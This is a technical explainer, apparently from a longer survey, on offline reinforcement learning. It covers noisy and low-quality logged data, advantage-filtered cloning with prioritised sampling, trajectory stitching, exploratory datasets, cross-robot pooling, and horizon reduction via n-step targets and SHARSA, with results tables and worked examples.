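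| Action noise in the log | 200 episodes | 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 69% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 81% | 61% |
| 0.02 | 62% | 58% |

Noise pushes the arm off its usual path, and the script's next action shows how to return. The cloned policy needs these examples because its own small errors also push the arm off the path. But noise also makes each recorded action less reliable. Averaging across episodes reduces this error, but with a quarter as many episodes, the remaining error is about twice as large.

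With 50 episodes, Belkhale and colleagues got much better results at both higher noise levels than at the lowest one. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that action noise becomes harmful when data are scarce. They didn't test a log without noise for this task, so their results can only show which of the three noise levels worked best.

Belkhale and colleagues also disturbed the arm's movement directly while recording the script's intended action, which varies the states without adding noise to the action labels. A disturbance of 0.2 spreads the states about as widely as action noise of 0.02. In tests with that same disturbance, clones trained on the disturbed movements succeeded in 82% of attempts, against 73% for those trained on noisy actions. With only 50 training episodes, the gap widened to 70% against 49%. At half these noise levels, the clones trained on noisy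 actions did no worse than those trained on disturbed movements. They succeeded in 58% of attempts against 57% with 200 episodes, and 48% against 31% with 50.

Human errors are harder to average out than Gaussian noise. On the same task, Belkhale and colleagues trained clones on 100 demonstrations from each of three groups of people, and success rates fell from 36% to 12% to 2% as the groups' skill decreased. The least skilled group gripped different parts of the nut instead of its handle, and averaging two sensible grips may produce an action that fails to grip the nut.

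### One step of improvement or several

All these methods require a choice about how far to move away from the recorded behaviour. The most cautious form of value learning estimates the Q-function of the behaviour policy and improves on that policy once. In the two-button example, one improvement isn't enough, because it still picks "left". On noisy data from seven Atari games, Kumar and colleagues found that a one-step method did significantly worse than CQL, even though they had tuned the one-step method using live play.

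Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, studied a related question about the actor. They started from TD3+BC, a descendant of DDPG that adds a cloning term to the actor's loss:

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bar Q(s,\mu(s))\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert\mu(s)-a\rVert^2}{n}\right].$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the actor's output, $\bar Q$ a rescaled critic and $n$ the number of action variables. TD3+BC already re-estimates values throughout training, but the cloning term always pulls the actor towards the recorded actions. Choi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to pulling it towards their average. For Fujimoto's imperfect demonstrations, that average would be roughly $0.7a^*$.

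Their alternative trains a chain of actors. The first stays near the log, each later one stays near its predecessor, and only the last one acts. To see why this could help, suppose the critic is exactly right and is a parabola with its peak at $a^*$, like the one in the hedging problem. If a single actor starts at $0.7a^*$ and its pull toward the log is weak enough to let it remove 80% of the error, it ends up at $0.94a^*$. If four actors split the same total step size, each halves the remaining error, and the last ends up at about $0.98a^*$. If the critic is wrong, the chain would also travel further in the wrong direction.

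On nine standard datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, the chain of four actors mainly made results less sensitive to the choice of $\alpha$. With a strong pull towards the logged actions, TD3+BC averaged 66.6 points and the chain 69.1. With a moderately weaker pull, TD3+BC fell to 41.9 while the chain rose to 79.9. With a very weak pull, the averages were 19.3 and 41.4. Choi and colleagues set the boundaries between these three ranges of $\alpha$ after seeing the results. In a fairer test, they chose the best setting on two of the robots and applied it to the third. The chain's lead was then smaller, at 78.4 to 74.8. The chain did much better on Hopper but worse on HalfCheetah.

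It's also unclear why the chain helps. When the later actors stayed near the first one rather than near their predecessors, the average score hardly changed. Part of the benefit may come from the first actor, which supplies the actions for the critic's targets and stays closer to the log than the single actor in TD3+BC. Choi and colleagues did not vary the noise in the logs or compare their results with cloning, so it's unknown whether taking several steps recovers more than taking one when the recorded actions are poor.

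## Large datasets in which good actions are rare

Most of the robot logs in the previous section came from experts, with some noise added. A large log collected from many sources is more likely to contain a few good decisions among millions of poor ones. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, built such logs in stages. Plain behavioral cloning failed on them, while a method that used value estimates to decide which actions to imitate kept working. Adding millions of bad transitions did little harm to this method's performance as long as the good ones stayed in the log.

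### Nine datasets per task

Grigsby and Qi used five simulated tasks with returns from 0 to 1,000. A two-legged walker and a four-legged robot have to walk, a cheetah has to run, a fish has to swim, and an arm has to reach a small target. For each task, they trained several agents, pausing training at regular intervals to record 50 episodes of the current policy. They then sorted the recordings into five grades by the policy's average return and mixed them into nine datasets. The table gives the number of transitions from each grade in each dataset, in thousands.

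| Dataset | 0–199 | 200–399 | 400–699 | 700–899 | 900 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-Expert | 0 | 0 | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| Ok-Expert | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Bad-Expert | 0 | 375 | 375 | 375 | 375 |
| VeryBad-Expert | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Signal 600k | 600 | 450 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| Signal 1M | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| Signal 3M | 3,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
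| Signal 4.5M | 4,500 | 2,000 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| Stitching | 4,500 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four Signal datasets contain the same amount of data from the three upper grades, so comparing them shows the effect of adding bad data. In the largest, the two lowest grades outnumber the expert grade by 65 to 1. No policy in the Stitching dataset averages 400 or more.

The grades describe whole policies, so data from a low-graded policy can still contain many good actions. For example, a walker that falls after five seconds may have walked well for the first four.

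### Cloning only the better actions

Grigsby and Qi's method, advantage-filtered behavioural cloning, imitates a recorded action only if it looks better than what the current policy would do. The difference is the action's advantage, which they estimate from four actions $a_i$ drawn from the current policy $\pi$:

$$\hat A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}Q(s,a_i).$$

Here $Q$ is the average of two critics, trained as in DDPG but with the lower of their two estimates in the target. The policy then minimises

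$$-\mathbb{E}\left[f(\hat A(s,a))\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

If $f$ is always 1, this is plain cloning. A binary filter sets $f$ to 1 for positive advantages and to 0 otherwise. An exponential filter, which IQL uses, sets $f=e^{\beta\hat A}$, so every action gets some weight.

Suppose the current policy's actions in some state are worth 5 on average, and the log contains actions worth 3, 6 and 8. The binary filter drops the action worth 3 and keeps the other two. Once the policy has moved towards those two and its average has risen to 7, the filter keeps only the action worth 8.

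Grigsby and Qi tried nine versions of the exponential filter on three standard datasets. The best version differed between datasets, and on a Walker2d dataset the scores ranged from 639 to 4,509. They therefore used the binary filter in their main experiments.

### Too few useful samples in each update

The neural networks here train on small random batches of 512 transitions. In a typical task, the critics gave more than half of the logged transitions a negative advantage, and in some cases up to 90%. These transitions take up places in the batch, but the filter excludes them from the policy's update, so the effective batch is smaller than 512. If 10% pass the filter, about 51 transitions remain, and the random error in the update is about three times that of a full batch. In Signal 4.5M, a batch contains only about seven expert transitions, and collecting more data in the same proportions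 would not change that number.

Many advantages are also so close to zero that small errors in the critics decide whether an action passes.

Grigsby and Qi's solution adapts prioritised experience replay, a technique that normally selects the transitions with the largest value errors. Their version selects those with the largest advantages:

1. Draw a batch uniformly from the whole log and update the critics.
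2. Estimate the advantage of each transition in the batch and store $p=\max(\hat A,\epsilon)$ as its priority, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number.
3. Draw a separate batch for the policy, with probabilities proportional to $p^{0.6}$.
4. Apply the binary filter, clone the actions that pass, and update the priorities of this batch.

The critics still train on the bad transitions, which are needed to distinguish good actions from bad ones. The policy is mostly given transitions that recently had a positive advantage, and it imitates only those that pass the filter again. This second check removes some of the actions that passed the first time by chance.

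### Scores as the data get worse

Each cell of the following table gives the average return of plain cloning, filtered cloning, and filtered cloning with prioritised sampling, in that order.

| Dataset | Walker | Four-legged robot | Reaching arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-Expert | 795 / 834 / 859 | 689 / 729 / 658 | 134 / 451 / 137 |
| Ok-Expert | 616 / 843 / 898 | 287 / 679 / 676 | 86 / 593 / 157 |
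| Bad-Expert | 422 / 828 / 812 | 244 / 570 / 886 | 49 / 916 / 905 |
| VeryBad-Expert | 341 / 839 / 856 | 212 / 482 / 825 | 33 / 947 / 917 |
| Signal 600k | 112 / 461 / 625 | 125 / 471 / 828 | 19 / 944 / 946 |
| Signal 1M | 87 / 586 / 826 | 101 / 455 / 878 | 20 / 954 / 964 |
| Signal 3M | 62 / 672 / 917 | 107 / 482 / 841 | 15 / 952 / 956 |
| Signal 4.5M | 69 / 502 / 828 | 99 / 540 / 728 | 17 / 947 / 961 |
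| Stitching | 44 / 467 / 538 | 101 / 393 / 746 | 26 / 936 / 945 |

Plain cloning's score on the walker falls from 795 to 69 as the proportion of bad data grows. With prioritised sampling, the filter shows no such decline across the Signal datasets, although the number of transitions from the two lowest grades rises from about 1 million to 6.5 million. Its score on the walker rises from 625 to 828, but the first figure has a margin of error of 180.

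Filtered cloning did worst on the cleanest data, scoring 451 when half the log came from experts and 947 when only a fifth did. Grigsby and Qi attribute the failures of prioritised sampling on good data to overfitting and instability, which milder prioritisation can correct. But the filter also did badly on good data without prioritisation, so another likely reason is that logs of good policies contain too few bad actions for the critics to learn from.

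The cheetah results show a similar pattern, with lower scores. Plain cloning scored higher than the prioritised filter on Great-Expert (349 against 84) but lower on Signal 4.5M (185 against 346). No method learned to make the fish swim well. The best score was 321, and none of the agents that supplied the fish data had reached 900.

Deliberately bad data are harder to learn from than random data. In a version of Mountain Car, Grigsby and Qi mixed one part expert data with nine parts of actions that turn the car around just as it is making progress uphill. The plain filter failed on this mixture, although it had worked when the nine parts were random actions. Grigsby and Qi suspect that so many records of the same few mistakes led the critics to overestimate the value of those actions. The prioritised version could still solve the task, but its results varied widely.

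Other learners also have trouble when good data are rare. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2023), CQL's performance in a maze dropped significantly as successful episodes became rarer. In *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023), Hong, Agrawal and colleagues combined random data for four simulated robots with good or mediocre episodes, which made up 1% to 50% of the mix. They then sampled episodes with weights proportional to $e^{G/\alpha}$, where $G$ is the episode's return, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly high returns count. With this weighting and 5% to 10% of better episodes in the data, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC performed as well as they had with ordinary sampling from pure expert data.

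This weighting is simple, but it needs complete episodes. Its theory assumes deterministic transitions, because when transitions are random, a lucky episode gets a high weight. Good fragments inside failed episodes also get little weight.

### Stitching fragments together

Stitching combines parts of different episodes into a course of action better than any single episode. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) gives the example of a robot folding a shirt. In one demonstration it folds the sleeves well but needs several attempts at the bottom, and in another it does the reverse. No single demonstration shows the best way to fold the shirt, which combines the sleeves from the first with the bottom from the second.

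FQI can stitch without any special machinery. Suppose a delivery robot starts in the lobby, and the log contains three episodes:

| Episode | First move | Second move | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lobby to hall, reward 0 | hall to storeroom, reward 0 | 0 |
| 2 | lobby to exit, reward 1 | none | 1 |
| 3 | side door to hall, reward 0 | hall to office, reward 10 | 10 |

In its first round, FQI gives the move from hall to office a value of 10, the move from lobby to exit a value of 1, and the move from lobby to hall a value of 0. In the second round, the target for lobby to hall is its reward of 0 plus the best value available in the hall, for a total of 10 without discounting. FQI therefore sends the robot from the lobby through the hall to the office, a route that no episode contains.

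A method that judges each move by the total reward of the episode it came from would choose the exit. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar three-state example to show that learners such as Decision Transformer, which predict actions from a desired total reward, cannot in general stitch together parts of different episodes, even with unlimited data. If the user asks for a total of 10 from the lobby, the log contains no example for the learner to imitate.

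Stitching can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. If a task has 20 stages, the behaviour policy picks the good action 10% of the time, and a mistake reduces the reward but doesn't prevent the next stage, then a flawless episode occurs once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Yet 1,000 episodes contain about 100 good actions for every stage. In the earlier 20-step chain, however, a mistake ends the episode, so the log contains few fragments from the later steps to stitch.

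Stitching is impossible if the log lacks a necessary link. If episode 3 had reached the office through a different corridor, nothing in the log would connect the lobby to the office. The link would also be missing if the robot in episode 3 could enter the office only because it carried a key. FQI could account for this only if the state included the key.

With continuous states, two episodes almost never pass through exactly the same point. *DiffStitch* (2024) points out that a value network can still connect episodes that come close to each other, because it gives similar states similar values. But two nearby points may be on opposite sides of a thin wall, with a long path between them. *ASTRO* (2025) objects to choosing connections by straight-line distance for this reason, and instead generates connecting movements that fit a learned model of the environment. *NEEDLEWORK* checks each proposed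 connection with a model of which states the robot can reach. Both methods can fill gaps between recorded states, but only as reliably as their models predict what happens there.

A learner can also fail to stitch episodes together when the dataset contains every segment of the route. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a navigation task in which some episodes lead from the start to a junction and others lead from elsewhere to the goal. When they added a third group of episodes that led away from the start in another direction, TD3+BC performed poorly, probably in part because its cloning term biased the policy towards the most common recorded move.

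Grigsby and Qi's Stitching dataset tests stitching less directly than its name suggests. The four-legged robot scored 746 after learning from policies that averaged below 400, but those policies could still have produced some excellent episodes. An arm that reaches its target in a third of its attempts might average about 300 and still supply many nearly perfect episodes. Picking out the successful episodes may have been enough to score 945 on the arm task.

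### Data collected without a task

The bad data in these tests came from agents training on the same task. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, instead collected data without any task. Eight exploration programs received internal rewards, such as rewards for reaching unfamiliar states or for producing outcomes that a model predicted badly. A ninth chose actions uniformly at random. Each program produced a million transitions, and Yarats and colleagues then calculated the reward each transition would have earned in a given task.

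Five learners were trained on the results: plain cloning, CQL, TD3+BC, CRR (a version of advantage-filtered cloning), and TD3. TD3 is an ordinary off-policy method, essentially TD3+BC without the cloning term, and has no protection against overestimating the value of actions.

TD3 usually did best. Trained on a single exploratory dataset from a walker, it nearly solved standing and walking but was further from optimal at running. It also stayed well below the best possible performance on a cheetah running task. Behavior cloning failed on exploratory data, as expected, because the recorded actions were not aimed at any task.

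The ranking changed when the log came from an agent training on the task itself, and TD3+BC performed best. Yarats and colleagues then replaced part of such a log with exploratory data, keeping the total at a million transitions. Replacing a fairly small share improved TD3 enough to match TD3+BC's result on the original log. With 25% exploratory data, TD3 did nearly as well on a new task as with 100%.

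A likely reason is broad coverage, which limits extrapolation errors and provides more partial trajectories to combine. Random actions alone don't guarantee broad coverage. On the walker, the uniformly random log was much less useful than the logs from exploration programs, which reached a wider range of states. On a robot arm, the random log was more useful, because random actions kept the arm near its starting position while the exploration programs moved it out of its working area.

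The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the specialised offline methods. Yarats and colleagues tuned them on a narrow, task-directed log, where strong conservatism is useful, and then used the same settings on broad, exploratory data. TD3+BC with a weaker cloning term would behave more like TD3. The experiment shows that conservatism tuned for narrow data hurts performance on broad data, but a method that adjusted its conservatism to the log might do well on both.

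*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why filtered cloning did worse than TD3 here. It compares ways of turning a trained value function into a policy. On exploratory cheetah data, cloning with exponential weights scored 71, while a policy that directly maximised the same kind of value function, with a cloning term for safety, scored 101. On a Hopper dataset from a standard benchmark, the two methods scored 53 and 52 respectively.

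Weighted cloning can only make recorded actions more likely, so it depends on the log containing good ones. Because the cheetah has six joints, even a million random actions are unlikely to include one close to the best for a particular state. A policy that follows the critic's slope can move towards the best action even if the log contains only worse ones on either side of it. As in the hedging example, this works only where the critic slopes the right way between the recorded actions.

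Performance also rose for all the learners when Yarats and colleagues increased an exploratory walker dataset from 100,000 to 10 million transitions. On the running task, however, the gains began to level off before TD3 reached optimal performance.

### Poor data from sixteen robots

Pooling data from different machines is one way to get a larger log. Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, did this with 16 simulated robots: nine four-legged, six two-legged and one six-legged. A single network controlled all of them and also took a description of each robot's body as input. In the lowest-quality datasets, each robot contributed 700,000 transitions from early in training and 300,000 from late in training, so good actions were much more common than in Signal 4.5M.

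With expert data, pooling made almost no difference. IQL averaged 63.3 when Abe and colleagues trained it on each robot separately and 63.4 when they trained one network on all of them. With 70% poor data and a command to walk forwards, the average was 39.4 with separate training and 37.6 with pooling, but the scores of some individual robots changed much more. Pooling raised the four-legged Unitree Go2's score from 13.8 to 52.4 and lowered the two-legged Unitree G1's from 78.9 to 0.9.

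Abe and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicting gradients. A gradient is the change to the network's weights that would improve one robot's policy, and two gradients conflict if they point in partly opposite directions. Conflicts became more frequent with more poor data and with more varied robots. Robots that gained from pooling had better-aligned gradients than those that lost, with a correlation of 0.82, but across only six robots. ANYmal B had the worst average alignment yet was hardly affected by pooling, so conflicts are probably not the whole explanation.

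To reduce conflicts, Abe and colleagues grouped robots with similar bodies and updated the policy for one group at a time. The table shows average returns for pooled training.

| Dataset | Cloning | IQL | Cloning with groups | IQL with groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, forwards | 63.3 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 63.5 |
| Expert, backwards | 67.2 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Whole training run, forwards | 49.7 | 54.6 | 51.9 | 54.6 |
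| Whole training run, backwards | 42.9 | 51.9 | 48.6 | 57.6 |
| 70% poor, forwards | 30.5 | 36.6 | 43.0 | 51.2 |
| 70% poor, backwards | 41.4 | 38.7 | 46.3 | 49.6 |

Without grouping, IQL beat cloning on three of the four mixed datasets but did worse on the last. Grouping helped both methods on the poorest data, where grouped cloning beat ungrouped IQL. How the network shared updates between robots therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between imitation and value learning.

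Part of the gain came from extra training steps, because updating each group separately means more updates per batch. In a separate comparison on the 70% forwards data, IQL scored 37.6 without groups, 44.2 without groups but with as many of the smaller updates as the grouped version, and 52.0 with groups. The choice of groups also mattered, since a simple split based mainly on the number of legs scored 34.5, worse than no groups.

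Some failures occurred even without pooling. When trained only on data from the two-legged robot Talos, 70% of it poor, IQL scored 3.3, compared with 108 on expert data. TD3+BC scored 74 on the same poor data, so the data contained enough information to learn to walk, but IQL failed to learn from it. When Abe and colleagues trained TD3+BC on each robot separately, it averaged 49.7 across all 16 robots, almost as much as the best pooled method achieved with 16 times the data.

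## One billion transitions and long tasks

The largest dataset in the earlier sections was a DQN replay run of about 50 million transitions. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained agents on simulated robot logs of up to a billion transitions. Standard value-learning methods fell far short of solving the tasks, and most of their scores barely changed when the data grew from 10 million transitions to a billion. Park and colleagues attribute this to the length of the tasks. Their proposed remedy works well on some tasks but makes the learner less tolerant of mistakes in the log.

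### The tasks and the data

The four tasks come from OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks in which an agent has to reach a given goal state:

- **cube-octuple:** a robot arm moves eight cubes to target positions.
- **puzzle-4x5 and puzzle-4x6:** the arm solves the game "Lights Out" on 20 or 24 buttons, where pressing a button also switches its neighbours.
- **humanoidmaze-giant:** a human-shaped robot walks through a large maze.

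The scripts that produced the data did not use the test goals. They moved random cubes to random places, pressed random buttons, or walked to random points in the maze, with some noise in the movements. Each trajectory lasted 1,000 steps, or 4,000 in the maze. The behaviour policy was therefore competent over short stretches, but its longer sequences of actions were not directed at any goal. A learner can still use this data by treating any recorded state as the goal and rewarding the agent for reaching it.

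Park and colleagues created logs of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. To keep other difficulties out of the test, they gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and dropped some test goals that might have required behaviour outside the data.

### A thousand times the data

The experiments compared four standard methods. Flow cloning is behaviour cloning with a model that turns random noise into an action in small steps, so it can reproduce several distinct behaviours instead of averaging them. IQL learns values from recorded actions only. SAC+BC resembles TD3+BC but has a stochastic actor. Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) trains a network to distinguish states that followed an action from randomly chosen states, which gives the value of the behaviour policy without bootstrapping.

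All four methods scored 0% on cube-octuple at every dataset size. The table shows success rates in percent for the other three tasks, and each cell lists the rates for the four dataset sizes from smallest to largest. The maze scores were measured after 1 million training steps and the others after about 5 million.

| Task | Flow cloning | IQL | SAC+BC | CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| puzzle-4x5 | 0 / 1 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 20 / 20 / 19 | 17 / 19 / 19 / 16 | 0 / 0 / 15 / 19 |
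| puzzle-4x6 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 18 / 13 / 12 | 9 / 14 / 14 / 16 | 0 / 0 / 2 / 12 |
| humanoidmaze-giant | 1 / 1 / 1 / 0 | 2 / 3 / 4 / 3 | 2 / 4 / 7 / 5 | 29 / 88 / 70 / 62 |

These methods score near 20 on the puzzles because they reach the first of the five test goals almost every time and never reach the other four. With a billion transitions on puzzle-4x5, IQL succeeds in 97% of attempts at the first goal and in none at the rest.

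CRL's apparent decline in the maze is very uncertain because its scores at the two largest sizes have standard deviations above 40 over four runs.

Training ran for 5 million steps with batches of 1,024 at every dataset size. That is about 5 billion samples, so training used each transition in the largest datasets only about five times. Longer training helped in the maze, where SAC+BC with 100 million transitions rose from 7% after 1 million steps to 36% after 5 million. But when Park and colleagues trained SAC+BC for 25 million steps on the billion-transition datasets, only the maze score improved significantly.

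Networks 35 times the usual size, with 591 million parameters, took eight days to train. Larger networks helped somewhat on some tasks but did not solve any of them, and made no real difference on cube-octuple. Transformers, more critics, a more expressive policy and other learning rates didn't close the gap either.

### Did the log contain enough?

Flat scores could also mean that the data lacked something needed for learning. To check this, Park and colleagues ran the same kind of script on easier versions of the tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons. The standard methods generally improved with more data on these versions, and Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the scripts provide enough coverage.

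That check is weaker than it looks, because the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of objects. Twenty-four buttons have $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, patterns of lights, so there are about 400 million combinations of pattern and button press. Park and colleagues estimate that the largest log contains about 10 million basic actions, such as button presses. Most combinations are therefore missing, and a Q-table would fail. A network can do better if it learns that a button affects only its neighbours, whatever the rest of the board looks like.

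The methods described below provide better evidence. One of them solved puzzle-4x5 in 95% of attempts with just 10 million transitions, so the data were sufficient for that task. But no method reached the fifth goal of puzzle-4x6 or exceeded 36% on cube-octuple, and missing data may still explain those results.

### How small errors add up

Each round of FQI carries value back by one step. If the goal is 4,000 steps away, the estimate at the start depends on a chain of 4,000 estimates, each of which may be slightly off.

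Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give an exact formula for a deterministic task without discounting. Let $Q_t$ be the estimate after $t$ steps along the target policy's path, and let

$$e_t = Q_t - (r_t + Q_{t+1})$$

be the error that the regression leaves at that step. If the value at the end of the path is known, the error in the first estimate is

$$Q_0 - Q_0^{\pi} = e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_{H-1},$$

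where $Q_0^{\pi}$ is the true value and $H$ the number of steps.

Suppose each leftover error has a size of 0.1 and the path has 4,096 steps. The first estimate is off by about 410 if the errors all have the same sign, but typically by 6.4 if their signs are random and independent. The training loss is equally small in both cases because it measures only the individual errors.

More data removes the part of $e_t$ that comes from sampling noise. But Xu and colleagues point out that errors also remain when the network can't fit the function exactly, when training stops early, or when the target network lags behind. A large log doesn't fix any of these. (A fully converged table would have no leftover errors to add up.)

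Park and colleagues tested this on a combination lock with $H$ states in a row. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one returns it to the start. Each step gives a reward of $-1$ until the agent reaches the end. The network receives each state as a binary code, and the codes are assigned in shuffled order, so it has to memorise the right action for every state.

In the locks and chains of the earlier sections, random behaviour needed exponentially many episodes because it rarely reached the later states. Here the data covered all states and both actions evenly, but the success rate of standard deep Q-learning still fell as the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states. It fell faster than that of a version that carries value back 64 steps at a time. The two versions had similar training errors, but the standard one had much larger errors in its Q-values, and these grew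 with distance from the goal. A larger network or a lower learning rate helped little or not at all.

In this test, errors accumulate and performance falls along with them. This is good evidence that the errors cause the drop in performance, but it is not conclusive because, as in the "Left or Right" experiments, errors in Q need not lead to wrong actions.

### Carrying value back many steps at a time

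The 64-step version uses an n-step return. Its target adds up $n$ recorded rewards before it uses an estimate:

$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n-1}+\gamma^n\max_{a'}\hat Q(s_{t+n},a').$$

With $n=64$, the chain of 4,096 estimates shrinks to 64. In the example above, the error at the start falls from 410 to 6.4 if the leftover errors all have the same sign, and from 6.4 to 0.8 if they are random. Park and colleagues made the same change to SAC+BC, using 25 steps for the puzzles and 50 for the other tasks.

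They also introduced SHARSA, which shortens both the chain of decisions and the chain of estimates. It treats the state reached $n$ steps later, called a subgoal, as an action.

1. Train one flow model to propose subgoals, given the current state and the final goal. Train a second to imitate the recorded action, given the current state and the subgoal.
2. Train $Q^h(s,w,g)$, the value of heading for subgoal $w$ on the way to goal $g$. Its target is the reward over the next $n$ steps plus $\gamma^n V^h(s_{t+n},g)$.
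3. Train $V^h(s,g)$ to match the average of $Q^h$ over the subgoals that the log reached from $s$.
4. To act, draw 32 subgoals, keep the one with the highest $Q^h$, and let the second flow model choose an action towards it.

A variant, double SHARSA, also draws 32 actions and uses another value function to pick the one that best leads to the subgoal.

The next table has the same format as the first. It includes hierarchical cloning, which uses the two flow models from step 1 without a value function, and HIQL, which learns values one step at a time but also acts through subgoals.

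| Task | n-step SAC+BC | Hierarchical cloning | HIQL | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cube-octuple | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 / 26 / 27 | 0 / 0 / 8 / 22 | 0 / 16 / 36 / 21 | 0 / 9 / 22 / 16 |
| puzzle-4x5 | 0 / 40 / 71 / 71 | 0 / 3 / 6 / 5 | 0 / 1 / 9 / 10 | 0 / 95 / 96 / 96 | 0 / 97 / 94 / 98 |
| puzzle-4x6 | 0 / 16 / 21 / 36 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 9 / 10 | 0 / 57 / 64 / 71 | 0 / 61 / 72 / 72 |
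| humanoidmaze-giant | 11 / 80 / 82 / 82 | 11 / 19 / 21 / 19 | 6 / 22 / 29 / 23 | 43 / 51 / 43 / 48 | 54 / 61 / 57 / 59 |

With a billion transitions, n-step targets alone raise SAC+BC from 16% to 71% on puzzle-4x5 and from 5% to 82% in the maze. The networks are the same size, so this is strong evidence that long chains of estimates were limiting the method's performance.

On the cube task, by contrast, n-step SAC+BC never succeeds, while hierarchical cloning, which learns no values, reaches 27%. SHARSA, which adds value learning to the same two flow models, does better than hierarchical cloning at 100 million transitions (36%) but worse at a billion (21%). So most of the progress on this task came from splitting the policy in two. Park and colleagues acknowledge drops like SHARSA's but don't explain them.

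On the smallest puzzle logs, ordinary SAC+BC did better than every method in the second table. That comparison may be unfair, because Park and colleagues tuned each method on the billion-transition logs.

### The price of longer targets

One-step targets leave out the behaviour policy's later mistakes. An n-step target also includes the rewards that followed the next $n-1$ recorded actions, which are not inputs to the regression. If those actions were mistakes, the resulting loss of reward lowers the estimated value of the first action.

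A small example shows how this can change the decision. A robot can take a ledge of 50 steps or a road of 60, and every step has a reward of −1. On the ledge, the behaviour policy sometimes slips, which adds a penalty of 20 but doesn't move the robot off course. Slips on the road carry no extra penalty. A robot that never slips should take the ledge.

At a slip rate of 2%, each recorded action on the ledge adds an average of $0.02\times20=0.4$ to the cost. One-step targets remove all of this added cost. Ten-step targets divide the ledge into five blocks and remove only the cost added by the first action in each, so the other 45 actions add $45\times0.4=18$. The table assumes unlimited data and perfect regression.

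| Steps per target | Estimates in the chain | Ledge cost, 0.5% slips | Ledge cost, 2% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 25 | 52.5 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 54.5 | 68.0 |
| 50 | 1 | 54.9 | 69.6 |

With a 0.5% slip rate, every version chooses the ledge. At 2%, two-step targets make the ledge and the road look equally good, and longer targets make the learner choose the road no matter how large the log is. The first few extra steps do most of the damage, but each further step still shortens the chain of estimates.

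Xu and colleagues combine both effects in an approximate formula for the error at the start of a task:

$$\text{error}^2\approx\frac{H}{n}L+\left(1-\frac1n\right)^2H^2\bar A^2.$$

Here $L$ is the mean squared error left by each regression, and $\bar A$ is the average loss per recorded action compared with the target policy. With $H=1{,}000$, $L=1$ and a loss of 2 per mistake, the one-step error is about 32 at any mistake rate. Ten-step targets reduce it to 10 if the log has no mistakes and to 21 if 1% of actions are mistakes, but increase it to 91 at 5%. The best target length therefore depends on the quality of the log as well as the length of the task.

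Park and colleagues' lock experiment could not show this effect. Each 64-step segment in the 64-step learner's data contained either 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones, so a mistake never followed a right action. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with segments in which each later action had a small chance of being wrong. The 64-step learner broke down even at the lowest rate, 0.2%, where 88% of the segments contained no mistake. The mistakes did not affect the one-step learner, but it got much worse as the lock grew. A combination lock is an extreme case, because one mistake loses all progress. In the robot tasks a clumsy movement usually does little harm, which is probably why 25- and 50-step targets worked there.

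Mistakes within a segment affect SHARSA less. If the robot slips, it usually ends up at a worse subgoal, and SHARSA assigns the low value to that subgoal. But $V^h$ averages over the subgoals the behaviour policy reached, so it values later segments as if the behaviour policy carried them out. SHARSA therefore improves on that policy only once, which was not enough in the two-button example from the first section. It may be enough in these tasks, since replacing the average with IQL's more optimistic estimate did not improve results.

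### Can a short horizon hide the right answer?

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Even with infinite data, a learner that sees only fixed-length segments can find two policies indistinguishable or rate the worse one higher.

One of their constructions is a series of choices between a "greedy" action, which earns 1, and a "patient" action, which earns nothing. A single greedy action sets a flag that triggers a large penalty at the end. Suppose there are 11 decisions and the penalty is 100. A learner that counts only the rewards from those 11 decisions prefers always being greedy, which earns 11, to always being patient, which earns 0. With the penalty included, always being greedy totals −89, so always being patient is better.

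This is a valid argument against objectives that cut off the future. It doesn't apply in the same way to n-step returns or SHARSA, although Nidadala and Guthi list short-horizon value targets among their examples. Both methods add the estimated value of the state at the end of each segment, which can carry the penalty back to earlier decisions. Ordinary FQI uses single transitions, the shortest possible segments, and with a table it still finds the optimal policy because the transitions share states. The state must include the flag, but one-step learning would also fail without it.

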